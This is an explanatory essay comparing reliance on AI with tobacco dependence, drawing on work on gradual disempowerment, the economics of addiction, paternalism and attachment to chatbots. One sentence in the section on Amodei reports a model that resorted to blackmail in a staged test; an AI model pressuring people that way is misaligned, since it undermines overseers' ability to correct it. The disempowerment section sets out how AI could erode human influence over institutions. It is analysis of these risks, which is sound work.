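# Tobacco as an analogy for convenient dependence on AI

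## The two things compared, and who compares them

The tobacco analogy compares people's reliance on artificial intelligence to smoking. AI systems now write letters, explain documents, give advice and keep people company, and most users turn to them to save effort or because they like it. Some writers suspect that this reliance harms people in ways they do not notice, or notice and tolerate. The cigarette is the best-known product of that kind. A large share of adults enjoyed cigarettes every day for decades while smoking damaged their lungs and hearts. Some countries then cut their smoking rates by more than half over about half a century.

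The comparison tends to mix two worries about AI. Convenient AI dependence is reliance on AI that users adopt because it saves effort or pleases them, and then find hard to give up. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden takeover. A smoker's relation to cigarettes looks much like dependence, but it is much less obvious whether we can learn anything from smoking about a whole society losing its influence.

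### The cigarette

People used tobacco long before the cigarette became a mass-market product. For most of the nineteenth century, American and European tobacco users chewed it, sniffed it, or smoked it in pipes and cigars. Workers rolled cigarettes by hand, which kept them expensive. In the early 1880s James Bonsack, a Virginian, patented a machine that could make over 100,000 cigarettes a day, roughly the output of forty hand rollers, and the North Carolina manufacturer James Buchanan Duke built a business on it. The price fell, and Duke could now make far more cigarettes than people wanted to buy, so he advertised heavily.

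The product had also become easier to use. Growers had learned to cure the leaf with indirect heat, which made the smoke mild enough to inhale, whereas most pipe and cigar smokers had kept it in the mouth. Safety matches made smoking portable, and in the First World War armies issued cigarettes with rations. A cigarette fitted in a pocket, lasted a few minutes and took no skill, and people could smoke one while working, drinking or talking. American consumption rose from about 50 cigarettes per adult a year in 1900 to more than 4,000 in the early 1960s. By then people smoked in offices, aeroplanes and hospitals, and hardly anyone remarked on it.

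Nicotine, the drug in tobacco, turns the pleasure of smoking into a habit. Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds and binds to receptors that normally respond to acetylcholine, one of the brain's own signalling chemicals. This triggers a release of dopamine, which reinforces whatever the smoker has just done. Someone who smoke twenty cigarettes a day at ten puffs each gets this reinforcement two hundred times a day, each time linked to a cup of coffee, a telephone call or the end of a meal. The brain also adapts to a steady supply of nicotine. When the level in the blood drops, within hours, the smoker grows restless and irritable and finds it hard to concentrate. The next cigarette relieves this discomfort, which earlier cigarettes caused, and the relief is part of what a regular smoker enjoys. Many smokers say they regret having started.

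Nicotine keeps people smoking, but it does not cause most of the deaths from smoking. The cancers come chiefly from other substances in the smoke and take decades to appear, while the reward from nicotine arrives in seconds.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might end badly for humanity without a villain or a crisis. Most other accounts involve one or the other, such as a person who uses a system to build a weapon or a system that turns on its makers. The paper first asks why large institutions today serve ordinary people even as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately exert control by voting, striking, boycotting and complaining. The larger part, it argues, is that economies, cultures and states cannot run without people, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

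In the economy, firms and households depend on each other. US household spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has accounted for about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Firms supply coffee because drinkers have money, and most drinkers have money because some other firm needs their work, so no one in the chain has to care about the drinkers.

Culture depends on people more loosely. An idea or custom lasts only if people adopt it and pass it on. Harmful ones spread too, but a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear along with it, which limits the damage.

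States need taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and a public that mostly complies voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues trace some of the growth of schooling and political rights to governments' need for educated workers and motivated armies. They point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, where governments need their citizens less and answer to them less. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order.

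AI loosens all of these ties by doing the work that people did. An employer can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and can do only one job at a time. Workers who see this coming have less reason to learn the trade, which speeds up their replacement. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less stake in its citizens' productivity, and one with automated surveillance and weapons has less to fear from mutiny. Machines can produce, and increasingly receive, songs, news and conversation, so what spreads no longer has to suit people.

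Nobody has to plan any of this. It is hard to resist because nearly every step benefits the people who take it. A firm that hands decisions to a better system beats a firm that insists on human sign-off. A lonely person finds company that is always patient. Kulveit and colleagues sketch two outcomes, and the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, would seem like a good time to the people living through it, with fast growth, efficient public services and less crime. People might be richer than ever while having less and less say in what the economy produced. In one simplified model in the paper, the share of tasks left to people falls to zero, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. A worker who judged the process by her pay would think it was good news for as long as wages were rising.

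For culture, the paper compares people's position to that of Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and reach wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy is rich.

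The obvious fixes may only move the problem. If a state taxes AI profits and pays the money out to its citizens, they keep their incomes but depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that gain from replacing workers can also spend the proceeds on persuading governments and the public to allow more replacement. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

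All this is argument, not measurement, and the version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is titled as a position paper. The historical evidence doesn't fit the thesis neatly. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that grew up while a state needed its people can survive a good deal of unearned income. (Norway never stopped needing its workers, though, and AI might remove that need.) The steady labour share can also be used against the thesis. It held through tractors and computers, and a sceptic can fairly read it as a sign that displaced people find other work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI could compete across almost all cognitive work. The strong form of the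 thesis, that human influence would be gone for good, depends on that forecast. The weaker claim, that institutions grow less responsive as they need people less, could be true even if AI falls well short of it.

### One tenant, three levels

Suppose a tenant dreads the letters she gets from the city housing office she rents from. She photographs one, and a chatbot explains in plain words what the office wants and drafts a reply. This takes two minutes, and the reply is better than the one she would have written. A few months later, she no longer opens official letters without the chatbot at hand. So far this is only a habit, because she could still read the letters herself if she had to and would just find it inconvenient.

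Some years later, she can no longer find the one sentence that matters in a page of official prose. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. She may also have lost her sense of when a demand is unfair, or when the draft on her screen gives away a point she would once have fought over.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) is mainly about this second kind of loss. Krook expects people to hand over decisions at first because they are tired or overwhelmed, and later because the machine's decisions are better, until a person who insists on choosing for herself has to accept a worse result. He compares this end state to a conservatorship, in which a guardian runs the affairs of an adult whom a court has found unable to do so. Krook assumes an AI that acts entirely in people's interests, and he holds that they would still have lost something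 that no reward could make up for. A tenant who has had ten years of correct rent bills may well reject that last claim, and evidence about skills will not settle the disagreement because the claim is a moral premise.

The housing office has also changed, for reasons unrelated to her. AI systems sort its post, decide its claims and draft its rules because they are quicker and cheaper than clerks. The clerk who used to listen to tenants and overlook a late payment has retired, and the office has not replaced him. The rules grow longer because no person has to apply them. Thousands of well-written complaints arrive, and an AI system answers every one. Rents may even be lower than before, but the tenants have lost their influence over the office that houses them. This is an example of gradual disempowerment in one city department.

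These losses can occur separately. The tenant's neighbour has never used a chatbot and reads official prose as well as ever, but he has no more influence over the automated office than she has. If she gives up the chatbot, the habit may fade in weeks and some of the skill may return with practice, but the office will not change. In another city, where clerks still decide and an elected council still listens, a tenant just as dependent on her chatbot still has a say in decisions. The levels are linked. People who cannot follow a rule are badly placed to object to it, and a public used to AI answers will probably accept an AI-run office more readily. But evidence about one level is not evidence about the next, and a remedy could end the habit while society's influence kept shrinking.

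Writers on AI risk often group the second and third levels together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists "enfeeblement", meaning growing dependence on AI for thinking that people used to do themselves, alongside mass unemployment and the concentration of power. It calls all of these systemic risks because each can result from decisions that make sense individually. For example, a newspaper short of money lets an AI system write some of its copy, or a platform filters posts by algorithm and ends up rewarding those that merely look trustworthy. The chapter notes that responsibility then spreads over so many actors that the usual ways of holding someone to account stop working.

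Smoking matches the three levels unevenly. The habit is fully comparable, but the personal harm differs. AI users may lose skill and judgement, while smokers lose their health, which doctors can observe and measure. There is very little to compare at the level of society, because smoking killed enormous numbers of people but did not make smokers' votes count for less or put smokers out of work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as a case of economic power influencing both state policy and public attitudes. Their example does not concern smokers' attachment to tobacco.

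### Who has drawn the comparison

Those who set AI beside tobacco have each taken a different piece of the history.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned in a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI developers who were not open about the dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid makers, who knew their products were dangerous and did not say so. The historical record supports his claim about tobacco. According to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026), the heads of the big American companies first acknowledged the hazards under oath in January 1998, four decades after top executives had learned of them.

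Amodei, however, has a commercial interest in the comparison. His company sells the product, and by his account a good AI company differs from a tobacco company in its candour, which Anthropic has made part of its brand. Rogelberg (2025), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, reports the charge that this candour is "safety theater", along with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that such warnings serve to frighten legislators into regulating open models out of existence. Amodei answered that some of the company's claims can be checked now and others only in the future (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). The disclosures under discussion concerned acute dangers: a model that resorted to blackmail in a staged test, and hackers who used Claude to spy. Candour about those dangers is worth having, but the tenant would not learn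 from it what ten years of easy letters might do to her.

The psychiatrist Allen Frances, a professor emeritus at Duke University, compares the two industries through lawsuits. In *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, written in 2026 with the lawyer Dov Grunschlag, he argues that governments were too weak to control the tobacco companies, that litigation reduced the companies' power, and that it could do the same to AI companies. As evidence he cites a fall in adult smoking in the United States from 43% to 12%, which he credits to the companies' $200 billion settlement with the states (he calls it a judgment). The figures are about right, but the inference is wrong because more than half of the decline came before the settlement. Smoking stood above 40% in the mid-1960s and had already dropped to about a quarter of adults by 1998, when the companies settled.

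Grunschlag adds that tobacco is addictive by nature while social media platforms are addictive by design, which he thinks is worse. But cigarettes are addictive through both chemistry and design. Nicotine is natural, but manufacturers developed the cheap, machine-made cigarette with smoke mild enough to inhale.

Bernd Stahl, who studies technology at the University of Nottingham, is more careful. His 2026 commentary for CNA, *If AI is addictive, who is responsible*, grants that generative AI is not medically recognised as addictive and that some researchers prefer the term "problematic use", though a recent paper by his own team finds strong evidence of addictive properties. He takes from tobacco the question of who knew what, and a model for cooperation in the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty through which governments agreed common rules. He points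 out that AI companies hold the user data that would show which features contribute to overuse. Any modern counterpart to the tobacco industry's private research is probably in that data. Stahl writes that "AI is not tobacco", and he limits the comparison to the user's habit and the resulting harm.

The last use of the analogy is the most hopeful. *AI and cigarettes*, a post on the web-development blog Go Make Things, disputes the belief that AI is inevitable. The author recalls that people once thought the same of smoking, but then restaurants went smoke-free, the advertising stopped, and smoking "became gross". He was responding to a dispute over whether the Firefox browser should include AI tools with better protections, which he likens to "healthier cigarettes" that draw in people who would otherwise have abstained. He bases this on an unsourced claim about vaping. He also puts the turn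 against smoking in the early 2000s, when American smoking had already been falling for more than thirty years, but he is right that a habit that looked permanent was not. People who call AI inevitable often mean that firms and states that abstain will lose to those that don't. The analogy helps least against this argument, the most serious one for inevitability, because smokers never faced it.

These four uses concern harm to users, dishonest companies and a public that felt it had no choice. All three could occur even if human influence over institutions were fully secure, so none of the four uses addresses gradual disempowerment.

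### How to test an analogy

Listing the ways AI resembles tobacco, or differs from it, proves little. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets a more useful standard in his entry on analogy and analogical reasoning in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. An argument by analogy moves from a case we know, the source, to one we don't, the target. First, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected, within the source, to the further feature that the argument attributes to the target. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it.

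Two of the entry's examples show why the relevance of similarities to the conclusion matters more than their number. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, circle the sun and take their light from it, and that some turn on an axis and have moons. He thought it not unreasonable that they too might hold living creatures. The similarities were real and numerous, but hardly any of them explains why there is life on Earth. In the 1930s, a pharmacologist named Schaumann saw that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed correctly that the compound would also dull pain. He had only one similarity to go on, but it came from the way the drug acts on the body.

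Testing the tobacco analogy means identifying the features of the tobacco case that caused its outcome and looking for each of them in AI.

| What did the work in tobacco's case | What it explains | What would have to hold for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quick reward, then withdrawal | Why smokers carried on | Users find stopping hard in itself, beyond missing a useful tool |
| Disease that rises with the amount smoked and appears decades later | Why smoking is a harm, and why smokers did not feel it coming | Heavier use causes a loss of skill or judgement that builds too slowly to notice |
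| A few manufacturers with private evidence of the danger | Why the public and the courts could blame someone | Developers know of harms that their users do not |
| No penalty for quitting | Why smoking could decline one person at a time | People, firms and states can cut back without losing ground to those who do not |

Some of these may hold for AI and others may not, in which case the analogy would be useful for some purposes but not others. For example, a finding that users suffer when they lose access to a chatbot would support the comparison of habits, but it wouldn't show whether the developers had hidden anything.

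The analogy may fail because nicotine can be separated from the smoke that kills smokers, as in a nicotine patch, while AI's attraction and its damage may be the same thing. The tenant likes the chatbot because it spares her the reading, and she loses the skill for the same reason. A chatbot that made her do part of the work would protect her better, but she would like it less.

Tobacco also differs from AI in the penalty for quitting, and this difference matters most at the level of society. A smoker who quit in 1970 saved money and lost nothing to colleagues who kept smoking. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions, or a country that forgoes the economic benefits of AI, will lose out to its rivals. They fear that the states with the strongest economies will be those whose people have the least power.

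## When a habit people enjoy still counts as a harm

Cigarettes cause lung cancer, but that does not settle whether an adult who enjoys smoking is worse off for it. Mountaineers also risk an early death for something they love, and most people would not stop them. Anyone who wants to interfere with smoking for the smoker's own sake has to show that it makes her worse off by her own standards, not only by her doctor's. The same question arises for a tenant who has a chatbot write her letters and is pleased with every one. Economists and philosophers have debated the question in detail for smoking.

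### The smoker who knows what she is doing

The best case for leaving smokers alone comes from the economists Becker and Murphy, who argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent plan. They call a person rational if she has stable preferences and considers the future consequences of her choices.

In their theory, each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking, which they call consumption capital, and part of this stock fades over time. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off, because her health declines and the same number of cigarettes satisfies her less. It also makes the next cigarette more valuable to her. Suppose a novice's well-being is 100 without a cigarette and 102 with one, and after ten years it is 80 without and 90 with. She is now worse off either way, but a cigarette improves her well-being by 10 instead of 2.

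A smoker who looks ahead considers both the price of the packet and the value of the later damage to her health and earnings. Becker and Murphy call the sum the full price. As she smokes more, both the full price and the value of the next cigarette rise. If the value rises faster, she is potentially addicted, because smoking more today then leads her to smoke more tomorrow. This is more likely for people who care little about the future.

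Someone could foresee all this and still start. For example, cigarettes might get a woman through the year after her husband's death. She values that relief at 50 and expects later harms of 40, including illness, expense and the misery of quitting. She starts smoking, and a ban would have left her 10 worse off. Becker and Murphy make a similar argument to critics who point out how unhappy addicts are. They write that many people take up a drug because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without it.

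The theory also explains some behaviour that looks irrational. For a strongly addictive product, people whose stock of past consumption is above a threshold drift towards heavy use, and people below it drift towards none, which would explain why few people smoke lightly for years. A period of stress can push someone over the threshold, and she may go on smoking after the stress has ended. Quitting abruptly also makes sense, because today's cigarette is worth less to someone who won't be smoking next month, so a heavy smoker who has decided to stop may as well stop at once. In the theory, failed attempts to quit are experiments with methods that didn't suit the smoker. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, neither group has yet found a way to change whose benefits outweigh the immediate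 loss.

As evidence that smokers think ahead, they cite the reaction to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. By one estimate they use, information about the risks had cut cigarette consumption per person by 34% eleven years later. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, even though the diseases were decades away for them.

If Becker and Murphy are right, a government may tax cigarettes to cover the costs that smokers impose on others, but it has no reason to protect smokers from themselves. But their definition of rationality is so broad that it includes a person who ignores the future entirely, and they themselves question whether such a person should be called rational. They also say people can become addicted to jogging, religion and music, and they regard many such addictions as beneficial. They are persuasive that a strong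 attachment is not in itself a harm.

### Present bias

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), accept the half of this theory that says smokers look ahead, and they found better evidence for it than Becker and Murphy had. American states often pass a cigarette tax increase some months before it takes effect, and most states' birth certificates record whether the mother smoked. Using records of about four million births a year from 1989 to 1996, they found that women smoked less once a state had passed an increase, even before the price changed.

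They reject the assumption that people carry out their plans. In laboratory experiments, people are much more impatient when they choose between now and later than when they choose between two later dates. Economists call this present bias. People give extra weight to what happens now, so they repeatedly choose what they had planned not to.

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 10 now and does her 15 worth of harm later, and she counts anything in the future at only 0.6 of its full value, a figure the economist David Laibson used in his work on saving. The harm from today's cigarette then counts as 9, so the cigarette is worth 10 − 9 = +1 to her, and she smokes it. When she thinks about tomorrow's cigarette, the pleasure is also in the future, so it counts as only 6. The balance is 6 − 9 = −3, so she plans to stop tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the pleasure counts in full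 again and she smokes.

Ordinary impatience would not produce this conflict. If a smoker multiplies by 0.6 for every day of delay, and the cost arrives one day after the cigarette, today's cigarette is still worth +1 to her. Tomorrow's is worth 6 − 5.4 = +0.6, because its cost is two days away and is discounted twice. She smokes today and intends to smoke tomorrow, with no inner conflict, so Becker and Murphy's theory describes her well.

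With a charge of 2 on each cigarette, today's cigarette is worth 10 − 2 − 9 = −1 to the present-biased smoker, so she keeps to her plan. In this example, she gains from a lasting charge even by the preferences she has when she wants to smoke, because she gives up today's +1 and avoids tomorrow's −3. The case for the charge therefore doesn't depend on Gruber and Köszegi's decision to judge policy by her long-run preferences, which a critic could call arbitrary. The consistent smoker would only lose from the charge, because if smoking less were better for her, she would already be doing it.

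The part of the cost to her later self that the smoker fails to weigh is called an internality. Gruber and Köszegi start from a standard estimate that a worker's life is worth $6.4 million, and they value an extra year at the end of a smoker's life at $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so each pack costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life, about a hundred times the usual estimates of what it costs other people. Gruber and Köszegi calculate that even if smokers gave everything beyond the current month 0.9 of its full weight, a much milder bias than in the example, the best tax would be at least about a dollar a pack higher than the costs to other people justify.

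Smokers could in principle buy self-control from a private firm, but the market would tend to undo it. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could sell a drug to cancel the effect.

Gruber and Köszegi concede that they have not proved present bias in smokers. Their model predicts almost the same response to prices as Becker and Murphy's, and their data could not distinguish the two. To choose between the models, we have to look at what smokers do about their own habit and how they feel about it.

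### What smokers do and what they regret

Becker and Murphy can explain why a smoker would use a nicotine patch, which makes not smoking less unpleasant. They have more trouble explaining why she would want to make smoking itself more unpleasant, since a person who keeps to her plans could just not smoke. Yet smokers regularly do this by betting with friends that they will quit, or by announcing that they will quit so that smoking will embarrass them. In one experiment that Gruber and Köszegi cite, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit.

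Smokers also repeatedly try to quit and fail. Of the 46 million Americans who smoked in 1993, 38 million had tried to quit. The average smoker tried about once every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Some of this could be the experimenting that Becker and Murphy describe, but Gruber and Köszegi point out that smokers would then have to learn very slowly.

The Surgeon General's 1964 report called smoking a habit and avoided the word addiction. In the 1988 report, Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded that cigarettes are addictive, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the processes behind the addiction resemble those for heroin and cocaine. His main criteria for addiction were that people use the drug compulsively, that it acts on the mind, and that its effects lead them to take it again. These findings made it harder to describe smoking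 as an ordinary consumer choice. They do not refute Becker and Murphy, in whose model smokers also become addicted but foresee this when they start.

Teenage smokers tend to underestimate how likely they are to keep smoking. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among the heaviest smokers, at more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to have quit were still smoking, slightly more than the 72% among those who expected to continue. These mistakes matter because most smokers start young. The Surgeon General's 2012 report on youth smoking found that 88% of adults who had ever smoked daily first tried a cigarette by the age of 18. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) tested Becker and Murphy's own model and found that younger and less educated people behaved much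 more short-sightedly than others. The widow who weighs 50 against 40 is therefore not typical of people who start smoking.

Most smokers wish they had never started. Fong, Hammond and colleagues (2004), in *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*, report a telephone survey of more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, conducted in late 2002. About 90% agreed that they would not have started if they had to do it over again, with little difference between countries. Regret was more common among older smokers, those who felt more addicted and those who had tried more often to quit. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, found a lower figure, 71.5%, in a national American survey from 2014. That is still a large majority, but it suggests that "near-universal" was too strong, or at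 least that the figure depends on how the question is asked.

Regret about starting does not prove that a smoker is choosing badly now. The widow might regret her habit once the bad year is over, although it was worth it at the time. Economists have therefore looked to cigarette taxes for a more direct test. If Becker and Murphy are right, a higher tax can only make smokers worse off. A present-biased smoker who knows her weakness may be better off, because the tax helps her do what she had planned.

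Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, compared changes in cigarette taxes with answers to happiness questions in national surveys, from 1973 to 1998 in the United States and from 1985 to 1998 in Canada. They used age, education, income and similar facts to estimate how likely each person was to smoke, because a tax rise would lead some smokers to quit and so change who counted as a smoker. When taxes rose, likely smokers became happier relative to unlikely ones in the same state or province. In the United States, each extra cent of tax was associated with a fall of 0.156 percentage points in the probability that a predicted smoker was unhappy. In Canada, the fall was 0.048 points per Canadian cent. The result held when they controlled for taxes on petrol and alcohol.

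The size of the effect is hard to believe. By the paper's calculation, a 50-cent tax in the United States would raise the happiness of someone predicted to smoke as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. The calculation also implies that cutting smoking by 60% would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers. The tax may still make smokers happier, but something else probably accounts for part of the estimated effect.

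European results on cigarette prices conflict. Odermatt and Stutzer, in *Smoking bans, cigarette prices and life satisfaction* (2015), found that higher prices lowered the life satisfaction of likely smokers. A British paper from 2016 found the opposite, according to *New research finds evidence that tobacco tax increases can improve smokers’ well-being*, a notice from Frontier Economics, the consultancy where one of the paper's authors worked. A tax may be unpopular even among smokers with strong present bias. A smoker who believes she will quit next week sees only a higher price, and one who keeps smoking has less money for everything else. Odermatt and Stutzer's finding on smoking bans is more telling. Bans made little difference to life satisfaction overall but raised it among smokers who wanted to quit.

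### The dispute over lost pleasure

The disagreement between these theories became a practical problem for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has regulated tobacco in the United States since 2009 and has to estimate the costs and benefits of its rules. When the agency proposed graphic warning labels for cigarette packs, its economists counted the longer and healthier lives of people who would quit, then subtracted the pleasure those people would lose, which removed half or more of the health benefit.

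The method comes from ordinary consumer economics. If a smoker would pay $12 for a pack that costs $8, the $4 difference is her consumer surplus. When a warning leads her to give up cigarettes, she loses that surplus. Counting this loss is sensible for most products. A rule that stopped people drinking coffee would deprive them of something they enjoy, even if coffee were bad for them.

Many health economists objected that the amount a smoker will pay is a bad measure of her enjoyment, because she pays partly to relieve withdrawal and may be trying to quit. The health economist David Cutler and colleagues proposed a "rational benchmark" instead. They would take smokers who seem to be making an informed choice, such as those who have a college degree or are not heavily dependent on nicotine, and use their behaviour to estimate how much others would smoke if they chose as freely. Smoking beyond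 that level would count as a mistake, and ending it would take away little real pleasure. In an illustrative case, this approach cut the deduction for lost pleasure to between 5% and 20% of the health benefit.

The method used to account for lost pleasure can decide whether a rule goes ahead. A warning label might produce health benefits worth $100 million and cost $60 million to introduce. Deducting half the benefit for lost pleasure gives the rule a net loss of $10 million, while deducting 5% to 20% gives it a net gain of $20 million to $35 million. The FDA never really settled which method to use. In its 2016 rule extending its authority to e-cigarettes and cigars, it avoided estimating lost pleasure and asked what the benefits would have to be worth for the rule to break even.

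Cutler's approach seems closer to the truth for cigarettes, given how many smokers regret starting and fail to stop. But some deduction for lost pleasure is right, because people who quit do miss smoking, and a few of them were content as smokers. The benchmark also assumes that education reveals what people really want, but a graduate may smoke less only because her friends smoke less.

### Mill, Goodin and Conly

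Even if smoking does smokers more harm than good, that does not by itself justify government interference. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill thought adults generally know their own interests better than officials do, and that people develop their judgement by using it.

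Mill allowed exceptions to his harm principle, and supporters of tobacco control have relied on them. The principle does not cover children. A bystander may seize someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the person wants to cross, not fall into the river. A person also may not sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up. A smoker who began at fifteen and can't stop partly resembles the people in each of these cases, but the comparison with slavery goes too far because millions of smokers have quit. Mill objected to any tax meant to make alcohol harder to get, but reasoned that a state which must tax something may as well start with what people can best do without. That reasoning would permit a cigarette tax, though not for the reasons Gruber and Köszegi give.

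The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *No Smoking* (1989), argues for more intervention while deferring to the smoker's values. People have preferences about their preferences. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish that she did not, so an official who helps her resist is siding with one of her own wishes against another. Goodin also doubts that smokers have consented to the risk, because consent requires understanding a danger and being able to refuse it, and addiction undermines the ability to refuse. The argument is weak for a smoker who understands the risk and is content to keep smoking.

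In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues for banning the sale of cigarettes because people reliably make mistakes about how to reach their own goals. Most smokers want a long and healthy life, which smoking makes less likely. She concludes that the law may overrule their choice of means if the measure serves their own long-term aims, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to achieve the result. Conly applies the same reasoning to large portions of unhealthy food, which critics see as a warning of how far her reasoning could extend. Officials also have biases, and they do not bear the consequences of a mistaken ban.

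A change to the earlier numbers shows where Goodin and Conly differ. A second smoker with the same bias might get 20 from a cigarette instead of 10, so smoking is good for her even if the later harm of 15 counts in full. She would pay a charge of 2 and keep smoking, but a ban would take the cigarette away. Conly has to argue that such people are few or that their loss is small compared with the lives saved. She may be right about cigarettes, but the argument would be much harder to make for a product that most of its users are glad to have.

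Goodin and Conly both rely on what smokers really want, and regret is one of the main clues to it. But smokers may have learned to regret smoking, because governments and neighbours have told them for decades that it is dirty and foolish. Smokers surveyed by telephone may also give the answer that sounds respectable. Fong and colleagues' own results lend the objection some support, since smokers who thought that society disapproved of smoking were more likely to express regret. Intentions to quit also vary far more between countries than the effects of nicotine could. *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea*, based on a 2020 survey, cites studies in which the share of smokers who intend to quit within six months ranges from 10% in Germany to 48% in Brazil.

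This is a serious objection, because stigma can make people regret something harmless. In the mid-twentieth century, many gay men regretted their desires, tried for years to suppress them and asked doctors for treatment. Other people's contempt had caused their distress, so the right response was to end the contempt. Taking their regret as proof of harm would have made things worse.

Smokers' regret has other sources. In Fong and colleagues' survey, it was also more common among people who worried about their health or the cost of cigarettes, or who thought that smoking lowered their quality of life. A smoker who learns about lung cancer and then wishes she had never started has learned something true, even if she learned it from a campaign that also shamed her. Smoking would cause cancer even if everyone approved of it. So regret is good evidence of a harm only when the damage does not depend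 on what other people think.

### Four signs of a harmful habit

Four signs help separate a harmful habit from a mere preference. The comparison below also explains how each can mislead.

| Sign | How a mere preference differs | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | A climber who has lost a toe to frostbite may still say she would do it all again | People can learn shame from others, or regret bad luck |
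| Failed attempts to stop | Someone who tires of jazz just stops listening to it | She may have tried only to please her family |
| Demand for limits | Tea drinkers do not ask their friends to fine them for each cup | People also want limits on harmless things that others despise |
| Starting before one can consent | An adult who takes up sailing can find out the risks first | Reading and religion often begin in childhood too |

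An early start is the weakest of these signs on its own, since nearly everything people care about has roots in childhood. It matters when stopping is hard, because an adult then has to live with a decision made as a teenager. Failed attempts to stop and a demand for limits are harder to explain away than regret, because anyone can tell an interviewer that they regret smoking, but a person who tears up her own money gives something up.

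Smokers show all four signs, and doctors can also point to diseased lungs. The tenant shows none of the signs so far. She started using the chatbot as an adult, has never tried to give it up, and would be puzzled by an offer to limit her use. A contented smoker of twenty-five might have reacted the same way, so her contentment does not show that the habit is harmless. If she has lost the ability to read an official letter, she may not find out until she has to read one without the chatbot.

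## Whether AI users are attached, and whether they regret it

The tenant with her housing letters shows no sign of a harmful habit, but other people use chatbots differently. Some talk to one every evening as they would to a friend or partner. Others hardly care which chatbot they use but could no longer keep up at work without one. Both groups would object if chatbots vanished. The first would miss them much as they would miss a person. A freelance translator who gets through twice as many documents with AI would lose half her income, though she might feel nothing for the software. She depends on it without craving it, as a taxi driver depends on his car.

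Many people have tried chatbots for emotional reasons, but far fewer do so regularly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT rather than apps built for companionship.

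### Losing access to a chatbot

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested immediately. Some wrote that they had lost a friend, and others that the change had disrupted their work. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies. OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates demand because only subscribers could choose the model. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people.

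Some users were clearly attached to GPT-4o, but their distress at losing it was more like the distress of losing a companion than nicotine withdrawal. A smoker whose brand disappears buys another, because any cigarette delivers nicotine. GPT-4o users had a newer chatbot, but some found it an inadequate replacement because they missed the way GPT-4o spoke. People also protest when they lose things they merely like. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, American customers complained until the company brought the old one back.

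We can't tell from the protests how many users felt this way, because contented users don't protest. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) surveyed about 4,000 users in November 2024, well before the protests. The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode reported slightly more distress than other users when the model's voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

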